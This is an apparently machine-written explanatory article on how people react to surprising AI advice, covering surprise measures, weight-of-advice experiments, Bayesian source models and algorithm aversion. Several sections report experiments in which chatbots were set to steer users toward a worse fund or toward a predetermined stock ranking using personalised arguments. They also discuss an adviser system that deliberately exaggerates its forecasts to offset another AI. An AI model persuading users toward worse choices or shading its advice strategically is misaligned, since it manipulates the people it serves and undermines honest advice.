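# How people respond to surprising or novel AI outputs, and what this does to their decisions

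## What makes an AI output surprising and how responses are measured

People who ask an AI system for an answer, a recommendation or a plan usually have some idea of what it will be. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study what happens when the system produces something else. They examine whether people change their own answer, what they conclude about the system, and whether they end up better or worse off for having asked. Much of this work grew out of research on how people take advice from one another, and its main methods are older than chatbots.

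For example, in 2000 the US standards body NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind them without explaining where they came from. Schneier repeated a rumour in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the seeds were scrambled English sentences. He also reported a $12,000 prize for recovering them, and people searched for a sentence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in "Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins" that one of its internal models had found the answer in under half an hour: the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced the bounty three years earlier, reproduced the result.

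### Surprise, novelty, disagreement and error

Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected an output to be and what it was. It depends on the person's beliefs, so the clock answer surprised those who were looking for a sentence but would have done little to surprise a cryptographer who had always suspected a clock. Novelty is how much an output differs from earlier outputs or known solutions. The clock answer had little novelty, since programmers routinely use the clock to start random number generators.

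Disagreement is a gap between the person's own answer and the system's. In the seeds case it came with surprise, but either can occur without the other. Someone who asks a chatbot to find fault with a contract they like expects objections. A person who expects a chatbot to get a long sum wrong may be surprised when it reaches the same total they did. Error is a mismatch between the output and the facts, and a person cannot infer it from any of the other three. The clock answer, for example, was correct even though it was surprising and contradicted the favoured theory.

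Researchers often conflate surprise and novelty. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes them. A person detects novelty by comparing a thing with memory and finding no match, and is surprised when it differs from what they predicted. Familiar things can therefore be surprising, as when a driver presses the unlock button and then finds the car door locked. Barto and colleagues suspect that novelty may always bring surprise, because a mind that is constantly predicting cannot have predicted an item it has never met. That seems too strong for AI outputs, since a user who asks for ten slogans unlike anything on the market expects unfamiliar slogans, even without expecting any particular one.

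Surprise and novelty also affect behaviour differently. *Novelty is not surprise* describes an experiment in which people made long sequences of choices and researchers fitted a learning model to those choices. Surprise changed how fast participants revised what they had learned, while novelty drew them to explore. People may therefore respond differently to an unexpected AI answer than to an unfamiliar one, and researchers who vary both at once cannot tell which caused the response.

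### Two ways to put a number on surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions. Two of them are enough for most purposes here.

Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave an output before seeing it. If the logarithm is base 2, surprise is measured in bits. An output the person gave a 1 in 2 chance has 1 bit of surprise, an output given a 1 in 8 chance has 3 bits, and an output the person was certain of has none.

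The calculation depends on what counts as "the output". Barto and colleagues retell an example from the information theorist Günther Palm, in which a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 astonishes people and a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 does not, though the two are equally likely. People sort draws into kinds, and the kind "the first six numbers" contains very few draws. Similarly, the exact wording of a chatbot's reply is always very improbable, but readers are surprised by the verdict, tone or method rather than the wording. Which of these a person attends to depends on their frame, the working assumptions they use to interpret the task and form expectations about its answer.

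Bayesian surprise is the size of the change in belief that the output causes. Suppose a searcher gives the sentence theory a probability of 0.8 and the clock theory 0.2, and thinks the AI system names the true origin four times in five, whichever it is. The system answers "clock". The searcher should have expected that answer with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so its Shannon surprise is 1.64 bits. Half of that 0.32 comes from worlds in which the clock theory is true and half from worlds in which the system is mistaken, which leaves the searcher at even odds. Bayesian surprise compares the beliefs before and after. For each theory, multiply the old probability by the logarithm of old over new, then add up:

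0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A second searcher might have the same starting beliefs but think the system picks between the two theories at random. "Clock" still carries 1 bit of Shannon surprise, because this searcher thought both answers equally likely. But the answer gives them no evidence about the seeds, so their beliefs stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the Bayesian surprise is zero. The standard illustration is television static, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* presents as the "snow-screen paradox". Every frame of static is a highly improbable pattern, yet a viewer soon learns nothing from the next one. Similarly, a user who thinks a system's outputs are noise learns little or nothing from them, however improbable they are.

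Modirshanechi and colleagues match the two measures to an older distinction between "puzzlement" surprise, how baffling an observation is, and "enlightenment" surprise, how much it taught the observer. They also describe measures that account for confidence, on the reasoning that a violated expectation should surprise people more if they held it firmly. They compute the Bayesian measure from the old belief to the new one, but other researchers compute it from new to old, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. In this example, the second method gives 0.32 bits instead of 0.28.

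In one study, measured changes in a language model's belief predicted human surprise far better than the model's own judgement of what was surprising. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. The researchers asked the model many times whether a hypothesis was true, both before and after it saw the test result, and steered the search towards hypotheses on which its belief had crossed 50% in either direction. People with graduate training in science and engineering then judged 1,620 hypotheses. Of those found using the belief-change measure, 67% also surprised the human judges. The figure was 11% when the researchers instead asked the model outright whether a hypothesis was surprising and steered the search by its answers.

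One weakness of that measure is that it compared every new finding with the model's initial beliefs. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that human experts found that 29.54% of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25% of those in social science, followed from discoveries the system had already made, so someone who knew the earlier results had no reason to be surprised. Similarly, an answer that surprises a user in the first week may be what they expect by the third, and an experiment that measures expectations only once will miss the change.

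### The judge-advisor design and the weight of advice

Most experiments on AI advice record how participants' answers change after they see the advice, and never ask for probabilities. In the judge-advisor design, a person (the judge) gives a first answer, sees advice, then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a sequence of this kind. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

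Where answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the AI system advises 160, and the participant settles on 115. They moved 15 of the 60 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and settling halfway gives 0.5. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The 60 in the denominator is the advice distance, which also affects how far people move.

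When a question has a yes-or-no answer, researchers can't measure how far people move toward the AI's answer, so they count cases instead. The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's, but this is misleading because it includes people who already agreed with the AI. If 70 of 100 participants hold the AI's answer before seeing it, 10 of the other 30 switch to it, and nobody switches away, agreement is 80%. That looks like heavy reliance, but only a third of those who disagreed changed their minds. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this objection to agreement measures in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and it is the main argument for recording participants' answers before they see the AI's.

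Collecting an initial answer requires participants to commit themselves before they see the advice, but many people who open a chatbot have no answer of their own yet. Researchers also can't tell from the final answer why someone moved toward the advice. A participant with a weight of 1, meaning they adopted the advice completely, could have checked it line by line or just wanted to finish the study. Distinguishing engaged from unengaged responses requires other evidence.

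### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is a person's belief that a system is reliable enough to depend on. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not the person trusts it. Researchers measure trust mostly with questionnaires and reliance mostly by observing behaviour. The two can differ because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, a person may have to use a system they have a low opinion of. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or see what the system can do.

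Published work uses these terms more loosely, so readers have to check what the experimenters measured. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each before answering again. The researchers set which side the model argued, so that some participants met an assistant with a record of right answers and others met one with a record of wrong answers. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the assistant with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. They describe the feedback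 result as people learning to "trust" helpful models, but the percentages measure reliance, since a participant may have sided with the assistant while doubting it.

Deference is narrower than either. A person defers when they let the system's answer replace their own assessment. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security hole they have the knowledge to spot. Valsorda responded to the seeds by rerunning the work instead, and anyone who accepts the clock answer because they have followed such a check is relying on the model's output without deferring to it. A person with no means of checking may do best to defer to a system that has a good record, but the quality of their decision then depends entirely on the quality of the output.

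### Overreliance and underreliance

To judge whether a response was a good one, researchers set what the person did against whether the AI system was right.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers need to measure both because an accuracy score alone can hide them. For example, if a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts every answer, the user scores 80%. That may be well above what they would score alone, but they have also accepted all 20 wrong answers.

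The table leaves out the person's first answer. If a person and the system start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the table counts this as overreliance, though the advice may have changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter score that includes only cases in which the two initially disagreed and one of them was right. It measures how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. This score is usually more informative for surprising outputs, because they so often contradict the user.

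Both versions require someone to know the correct answer, and nobody does for many of the questions people now ask chatbots. A man might ask whether to leave his job to look for something better, expect encouragement, and get a careful case for staying. The advice surprises him, but neither row of the table applies, whether or not he follows it. Ibrahim and colleagues list other problems. A long reply can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. A user can accept an argument and reject the recommendation it supports, or the reverse. In a conversation of twenty turns, there may be no point where a first answer ends and advice begins, because the system has influenced the question throughout.

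Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how well an AI's advice fits a person's own values instead of whether it is correct. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisors that may share their decision, their reasons, both or neither. Separating decisions from reasons matters because people tend to examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion. Such a study can show which advice people prefer, but not whether they are right to prefer it.

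Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by results instead. By their definition, a person relied appropriately if they used the system and achieved what they wanted, and overrelied if they used it and did not. They underrelied if they didn't use it, failed, and would have succeeded by relying on it. The man with the job question could be classified this way, perhaps some weeks later. But luck would affect the classification, since sound advice can turn out badly and poor advice can turn out well. Underreliance also depends on what would have happened if he had listened, which nobody can observe in a single case.

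## How far a surprising answer should move a person, and how far it does

In the seeds example, one searcher thought the AI system was right four times in five and another thought it was guessing, and neither changed that opinion after seeing the answer. Real users' opinions are less fixed, and someone who gets an odd answer from a chatbot starts to wonder about the chatbot as well as the question. The answer is evidence about both. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a small probability model of a source whose reliability is unknown. Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and Olsson (2018) used models of this kind to study how a message's content changes people's opinion of its source.

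### One message, two changes of belief

Suppose a boiler keeps losing pressure. Its owner asks a chatbot why, and the chatbot blames a particular valve. What the owner should now believe depends on three numbers:

- h is the probability the owner gave the claim before asking. Here it is 0.1, since the owner thought the valve an unlikely culprit.
- r is the probability that the chatbot is reliable, here 0.7. In the model, a reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and never if it is false.
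- a is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim. Its answers have no connection with the truth. Here a is 0.5, because an unreliable chatbot would blame this valve in half of all complaints about pressure.

The owner could see the answer "the valve" in two cases. Either the chatbot is reliable and the valve is faulty, which has probability r × h = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or the chatbot is unreliable and blames the valve anyway, which has probability (1 − r) × a = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total probability of seeing this answer is 0.22.

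The chatbot is reliable in 0.07 of that 0.22, so trust in it falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. The valve is at fault in the same 0.07 and also in a tenth of the remaining 0.15, where the chatbot is right by luck. Belief in the claim therefore rises from 0.1 to (0.07 + 0.015) / 0.22, or about 0.39. The owner should take the valve far more seriously than before and also trust the chatbot less. These changes are consistent because both follow from the same calculation.

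If an unreliable chatbot would instead pick a culprit at random from a hundred parts, a becomes 0.01 and the other inputs stay the same. The second route then contributes 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, and the total falls to 0.073. Trust rises to 0.07 / 0.073 and belief in the claim to 0.0703 / 0.073, both about 0.96. The table adds two more values of a and the Shannon surprise of the message.

| Chance that an unreliable source says it (a) | Surprise of the message | Belief in the claim (was 0.1) | Trust in the source (was 0.7) |
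|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 bits | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 bits | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Trust stays exactly where it was when a is 0.1, the same as h. To see why, note that a reliable source asserts the claim only when it is true, and the owner expected that with probability h. An unreliable source asserts it with probability a. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the source is reliable get multiplied by the ratio of the two:

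odds of reliability afterwards = odds of reliability before × h / a

The same result follows from comparing the new level of trust, rh / (rh + (1 − r)a), with the old level, r. The new level is higher when, after dividing by r and clearing the fraction, h > rh + (1 − r)a, which simplifies to h > a. So trust rises only if the probability the person gave the claim beforehand was higher than the probability that an unreliable source would assert it.

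Belief in the claim follows a different rule. An assertion multiplies the claim's odds by 1 + r / ((1 − r)a), which is about 5.7 when a is 0.5 and about 234 when a is 0.01. The multiplier is always more than 1, so in this model an assertion never makes its own claim less believable, however far-fetched the claim is. An assertion could lower belief only if the source were less accurate than random guessing, like a salesman who steers customers to the inferior product.

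### Why an unlikely answer can be strong evidence

The most surprising message in the table is also the most convincing. A chatbot with no idea what was wrong with the boiler would hardly ever have named that valve out of a hundred parts, so it most likely named the valve because the valve was faulty. A vague or popular answer is much less convincing, because a source that knows nothing could easily have given it.

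Being unlikely isn't enough, because h also matters. If the owner had given the valve only one chance in a thousand, the answer from the hundred-part chatbot would lower trust to 0.19 and raise belief in the claim to 0.19. The claim would still go from nearly ruled out to worth checking with a torch.

The hard number to estimate is a, because it depends on which mistakes a system tends to make, and those are seldom spread evenly. A chatbot trained on thousands of forum posts blaming one valve may blame it whether or not it is at fault. For that valve a is high, so the familiar answer deserves less credit than a strange one from the same chatbot. Specific detail can also mislead. When a chatbot invents a court case with a name and a date, a is tiny because it could have invented countless others. But a lawyer would have given that case almost no chance of being the relevant precedent, so h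 is tiny too, and only the ratio of the two affects trust.

The model also oversimplifies reliability. A real system may be dependable on boilers but very poor on case law, and even a good one sometimes makes mistakes. Asking the same chatbot twice is also not the same as consulting two independent sources, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again.

### From claims to numbers

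Most advice experiments ask for a number, where the question becomes how far to move. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use the standard Bayesian answer for a source whose reliability is known. A person starts with a best guess and some uncertainty around it, and believes that the adviser reports the truth plus random error. The best final answer is then

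final answer = (first answer + k × advice) / (1 + k)

where k is the variance of the person's own uncertainty divided by the variance of the adviser's error. If the two are equally uncertain, k is 1 and the person should go halfway. The weight of advice is k / (1 + k), and advice distance doesn't appear in it. Such a person goes halfway to an adviser who differs by 10, and halfway to one who differs by 1,000.

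That seems reckless if there is any chance that the adviser is broken. Combining the two models shows what a more careful person would do. Suppose a person's first answer is 100, as in the weight-of-advice example, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20. With probability 0.7, the adviser is reliable and has errors of the same size. Otherwise, the adviser is useless and names any number between 0 and 1,000 with equal probability.

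| Advice | Distance | Trust afterwards | Weight of advice | Shift | Shift with trust fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 160 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 23.3 | 30 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 50 |

A reliable adviser would probably give advice of 110 and a useless one probably wouldn't, so the person's trust goes up. Trust falls below its original level once the advice is about 65 away from the person's own estimate, and at a distance of 100 the person has almost no trust in the adviser. As the distance grows, the person gives the advice less and less weight, while the shift in their estimate first grows and then shrinks.

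So a person who discounts distant advice isn't necessarily being stubborn. How sharply they should discount it depends on how often they think good advisers make large errors. The table assumes a bell curve, which makes such errors very rare. Someone who expects even a good adviser to make them occasionally should discount distant advice less sharply, and the amount they move toward it might keep growing over a much wider range of distances.

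### How people treat distant advice

In 2004, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv asked people for the dates of historical events, then showed them advice at a near, intermediate or far distance from their own answers. They gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Yaniv and Milyavsky followed up in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*. They asked students for the dates of 24 events from the last 300 years, then showed them two, four or eight other students' estimates and let them revise their answers. Students earned a 25-cent bonus for each final answer with a lower than average error, which gave them a reason to use the estimates well.

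The participants' revisions matched a rule that Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming, which means dropping the opinions farthest from one's own and combining the rest. Their accuracy improved substantially, but a different kind of trimming would have helped more. Dropping an outlier is often sensible if people measure its distance from the whole group of opinions, but these participants measured it from their own. A student whose guess was a century off and who saw four estimates clustered near the right date would have tended to discard some of them.

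People also give too little weight to advice in general. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which participants moved only 20 to 30% of the way to an adviser's estimate, and another in which considering one randomly chosen fellow student's opinion cut people's error by about 20%. They say people underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the reasons for anyone else's. A more recent experiment in *Communications Psychology* also found that people use advice less than they could, according to University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026). The paper's title describes people's use of advice as "adaptive yet suboptimal".

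In an older experiment on persuasion, Bochner and Insko advised people to sleep a certain number of hours a night, ranging from eight to none across conditions. As the number fell, people moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it, produced more counterarguments, and tended to disparage the source. This roughly fits the source model, since a claim that nobody needs any sleep is also evidence that its writer is unreliable.

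### Low weight at both ends

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that earlier experiments had missed part of how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. Yaniv had sorted advice into three bins, with the far bin almost four times as distant as the near one, so the results could not show changes within a bin. Another team had recorded only whether people gave advice more than half the weight. Schultze and colleagues ran six experiments, treating distance as a continuous quantity and measuring both the weight and how far people shifted their estimates.

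People gave advice little weight when it was far from their own answer or very close to it, and the most weight in between. The low weight on close advice came mostly from people who didn't change their answer at all. If someone dates a treaty to 1815 and the adviser answers 1817, the difference hardly seems worth adjusting for. Schultze and colleagues call the range in which people treat two numbers as the same a region of practical equivalence, and its size varies by person and question. An average weight can hide how many people didn't move. If seven people out of ten keep their answer and three go halfway to the advice, the average weight is 0.15, though nobody moved 15% of the way.

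The shift, by contrast, kept growing as the advice got farther from the first answer. People moved more years, kilometres or percentage points toward it, even though they covered a smaller share of the gap. A surprising AI output can therefore change a person's answer a lot even when they discount it heavily. Someone who gives a weight of 0.2 to advice that is 500 away moves by 100, while someone who gives a weight of 0.5 to advice that is 20 away moves by 10.

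There are two competing explanations for the pattern. Yaniv drew on social judgement theory, which grew out of research on attitudes in the 1950s and 1960s. It holds that people find a range of positions acceptable, and that they move toward a message inside that range but resist one far outside it. Advice should therefore shift people most when it is moderately distant from their own opinion, and less when it is very close or very far. Schultze and colleagues instead proposed a stimulus-response model, which treats distance like the intensity of a light or a sound. More distant advice produces a stronger response, although each extra unit of distance may add less than the one before, just as a second lamp brightens a room less than the first.

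Social judgement theory and the stimulus-response model are difficult to distinguish by the weight of advice alone. Suppose, using made-up formulas, that the weight falls from 0.6 by 0.005 for each unit of distance under social judgement theory, and that the shift is twice the square root of the distance under the stimulus-response model.

| Distance | Social judgement theory: weight | Shift | Stimulus-response model: weight | Shift |
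|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 17.9 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 20 |

In both cases the weight falls steadily, so an experimenter with noisy data might not notice any difference. But in the first case the shift drops after peaking at a distance of 60, while in the second it never drops. Adding a region of practical equivalence to either theory produces the dip for near advice, so the dip doesn't distinguish between them either. The steady growth of the shift does, and it favours the stimulus-response model.

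The result also fits poorly with the idea that people are good Bayesians about sources of unknown reliability, because in the joined model above, as in social judgement theory, the shift eventually collapses. Participants may not have revised their trust in the adviser much, or they may have expected good advisers to be far off occasionally. The advice may also never have been strange enough. Dates and distances from a fellow participant are seldom absurd, and someone who estimates a road journey at 300 kilometres and reads "40,000" might behave differently.

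### Near advice as confirmation

Advice that matches a person's own answer gives them no reason to change it, but it can still affect their confidence. Schultze and colleagues found that the closer the advice was to participants' first answer, the more confident they reported becoming in their final one. The researchers call this social validation.

If the adviser formed their opinion independently, a boost of this sort is reasonable. Two people who arrive separately at 1815 are more likely to be right than one. It is less reasonable when the agreement comes cheaply, for example because a chatbot has picked up the user's opinion from the wording of the question. In the terms of the source model, a is then close to 1, and hearing the answer tells the user almost nothing. An experimenter who recorded only the weight of advice would see no influence at all in such a conversation. (What contradiction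 does to confidence is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

### First whether to use the advice, then how much

Many people leave their answer alone, and those who change it often change it a lot. This suggests that taking advice may involve two decisions. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed an "activation-integration" model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and, if so, then decides how much weight to give it.

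They tested the model on more than 1,100 crowdworkers, using four kinds of two-option question. Participants decided which of two art periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider running from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, saw advice, and answered again. Half of them thought the advice came from a person and half thought it came from an AI system. Both groups saw the same advice, built from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and were told that the source was 80% accurate, so any difference between the groups came from whether the advice was labeled as human or AI.

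Labelling the advice as AI or human affected whether people used it. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted people as using the advice if they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, which happened in 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task. More people used the AI's advice for paintings, cities and incomes, and more used the human advice for sarcasm. This matched what participants thought each source was good at. About two thirds expected AI to beat the average person on paintings and incomes, and 62% expected this for cities, but 80% expected the person to be better at sarcasm. Once people used the advice, the label made little difference to how far they moved the slider. The researchers found much the same when they asked dermatologists whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

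On the paintings, advice labelled as AI raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, while identical advice labelled as human raised it by 7.1. Participants who saw the human label gained less because they left more of the good advice unused.

An average weight of 0.3 could thus describe a crowd in which everyone goes 30% of the way, or one in which three people in ten adopt the advice and seven ignore it. The remedies would differ, since people who ignore advice may need a reason to consider it, while those who adopt it wholesale may need a reason to check it more carefully. The near end of Schultze and colleagues' curve, where the advice is close to the person's own answer, reflects the decision whether to use the advice at all, because it came from people who kept their answer. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the person's confidence on the individual question, the advice's confidence,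 and whether the person and the advice agreed also mattered consistently.

People can dismiss an adviser at this first step because of what the adviser recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that when an AI recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect on experts' evaluations of the investment. The experts believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to put into words, and that an AI system couldn't use such knowledge well. The recommendation did prompt them to re-examine the investment on those tacit criteria, and they often came to a different conclusion. The same experts didn't show this asymmetry with human advisers.

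This is an example of the source model in a professional setting. The experts asked how an AI system could have come to recommend investing, decided that no sound method could have produced that recommendation, and gave it no weight. Whether they were right depends entirely on whether their belief about what AI can do was accurate. Such beliefs go out of date quickly, and an expert who never gives weight to a positive recommendation has little chance of finding out that their own belief is outdated.

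### Distance from an AI adviser

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, looked at initial distance when the AI's advice came through a conversation instead of as a single number. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, giving them a case for and against each. The participants then discussed the stocks with an AI system and ranked them again. The system argued for a ranking that the researchers had picked beforehand, regardless of the participant's own. The stocks were about equally good, so there was no correct order.

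Participants who began farther from the AI's ranking moved more toward it, but they also rated its advice as less correct. The larger movement fits the growing shift that Schultze and colleagues found. But part of it may be arithmetic, because someone who starts with the AI's exact ranking cannot move toward it, and even a participant who reshuffled the stocks at random would tend to move more toward it if they started farther away.

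The people who moved most thought least of the advice, which is normal in the source model. When a is 0.5, a boiler owner who gave the valve a probability of 0.1 goes up to 0.39, while an owner who started at 0.9 goes up only to 0.98, so the first owner moves much more but still believes the claim much less.

The effect of personalisation is harder to reconcile with any model of good reasoning. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, while the recommendation and evidence stayed the same. Of this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking of the stocks, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking were roughly doubled. They noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but didn't rate it as more correct or more trustworthy. The AI was using their priorities to argue for a ranking that researchers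 had assigned in advance. A tailored argument could be useful if it instead helped someone see which stock suited their priorities.

### Two advisers at once

People increasingly have more than one AI system to ask, as when an employee gets a forecast from the company's software and then checks it with a chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri studied this with 69 participants in an online game about managing a city. Players forecast a figure for a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. In rounds with both an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", they gave some weight to each and about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

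If a person trusts two advisers and themselves equally, the Bayesian formula for known reliability gives each of the three forecasts a third of the weight. A first forecast of 100 with advice of 160 and 190 would become 150. Adding a second adviser reduces the weight on the first adviser's forecast as well as on the person's own. If the person had used only the company's system and not the chatbot, they would have moved halfway toward the system's forecast.

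This gives an adviser a motive to exaggerate. Suppose the company's system calculates that the right forecast is 150 and predicts that the chatbot will suggest 130. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple policy of overshooting by the size of the chatbot's error. Here the system would advise 170, so that the two recommendations average 150. In their experiment, this reduced the error in people's final forecasts but didn't remove it. One reason is that people also give weight to their own forecasts. Someone who gives a third of the weight to their own forecast of 100, and splits the rest equally between the two recommendations, ends up at about 133. The system would have to advise 220 to bring them to 150.

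The calculation assumes that people take each recommendation at face value. Once they suspect that an adviser is exaggerating to make up for the chatbot, they learn less about the answer from a number far from their own, and more about the adviser's strategy. They may then correct for the exaggeration too, and the adviser would have to exaggerate further. If the advice were honest, users could at least learn how much weight to give it.

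### Preferring a person, following the machine

If trust determined how far advice moves people, those who prefer human advice would give AI advice less weight. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested this with investment decisions in three experiments on more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report from November, describes the design. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or from AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest in a series of options, with real money at stake. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI adviser and let them change the amount after seeing the adviser's recommendation.

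In all three experiments, AI advice moved people about as far as human advice did. In the one that also measured trust, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations. Antipov, Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice looks useful.

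In an earlier report, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and another 578 played 26 rounds. The average weight of advice in the first study was 0.43, meaning that participants moved a little less than halfway toward the advice. The average preference for human advisers was mild, at 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) through 50 (indifferent) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Participants with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, and a later conference abstract of the same title repeats that finding for all 716 people. The claim that even people strongly opposed to AI follow it just as readily therefore goes further than this earlier evidence, in which most people had no strong preference.

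These experiments also gave everyone advice through random assignment, whereas people outside the laboratory choose whom to ask. Most of Musso and Kappes's participants would rather have asked a person. That preference might keep people from ever seeing an AI's advice, even if it makes little difference to how they treat the advice once they have it. A similar gap between people's attitudes to AI advice and its influence on them appears outside finance. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, reports that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both about everyday moral dilemmas.

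Other researchers have found that the label matters. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that 3,600 Americans preferred human analysts' predictions for the S&P 500 share index to an AI's. HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) describes experiments with one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which human involvement made people more willing to follow AI advice. The two-stage model could reconcile these findings with those of Musso and Kappes, because in that model the label's effect depends on people's beliefs about who is good at the task. Those beliefs may well differ between a forecast of the whole stock market and a simple investment game.

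None of this shows whether people adjusted by the right amount. Antipov notes that the three experiments didn't test how good the AI's investment advice was, so a weight of 0.43 might have been too high or too low. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by having people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers paid to persuade also steered people, but less effectively.

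The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as the bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest in the outcome. Under the source model, that disclosure should have mattered a great deal. An adviser with a stake in one fund will recommend it whether or not it is the better choice, so *a* is close to 1. With the numbers from the boiler example, such a recommendation should raise belief in the claim only to 0.27 and cut trust in the adviser to 0.19.

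## How strange mistakes change trust in an AI system

People often find out whether an AI system was right, and some of its mistakes are ones that hardly any person would make. Someone who has just read a chatbot's clear summary of a tax treaty may ask it to count the chairs in a photograph, get the wrong number, and begin to doubt the summary. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge a whole system from one odd answer.

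### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The studies also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both make the same mistake.

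People can lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person because they expected fewer mistakes from it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an algorithm is good, and thinks a good algorithm misses badly 2% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. One bad miss cuts their confidence to 26%. If they are also 90% sure that a human forecaster is good, but think a good forecaster misses badly 20% of the time and a poor one 50%, the same miss cuts their confidence only to 78%. Both reactions are reasonable given those expectations, but it is a mistake to expect any algorithm to predict uncertain events almost perfectly.

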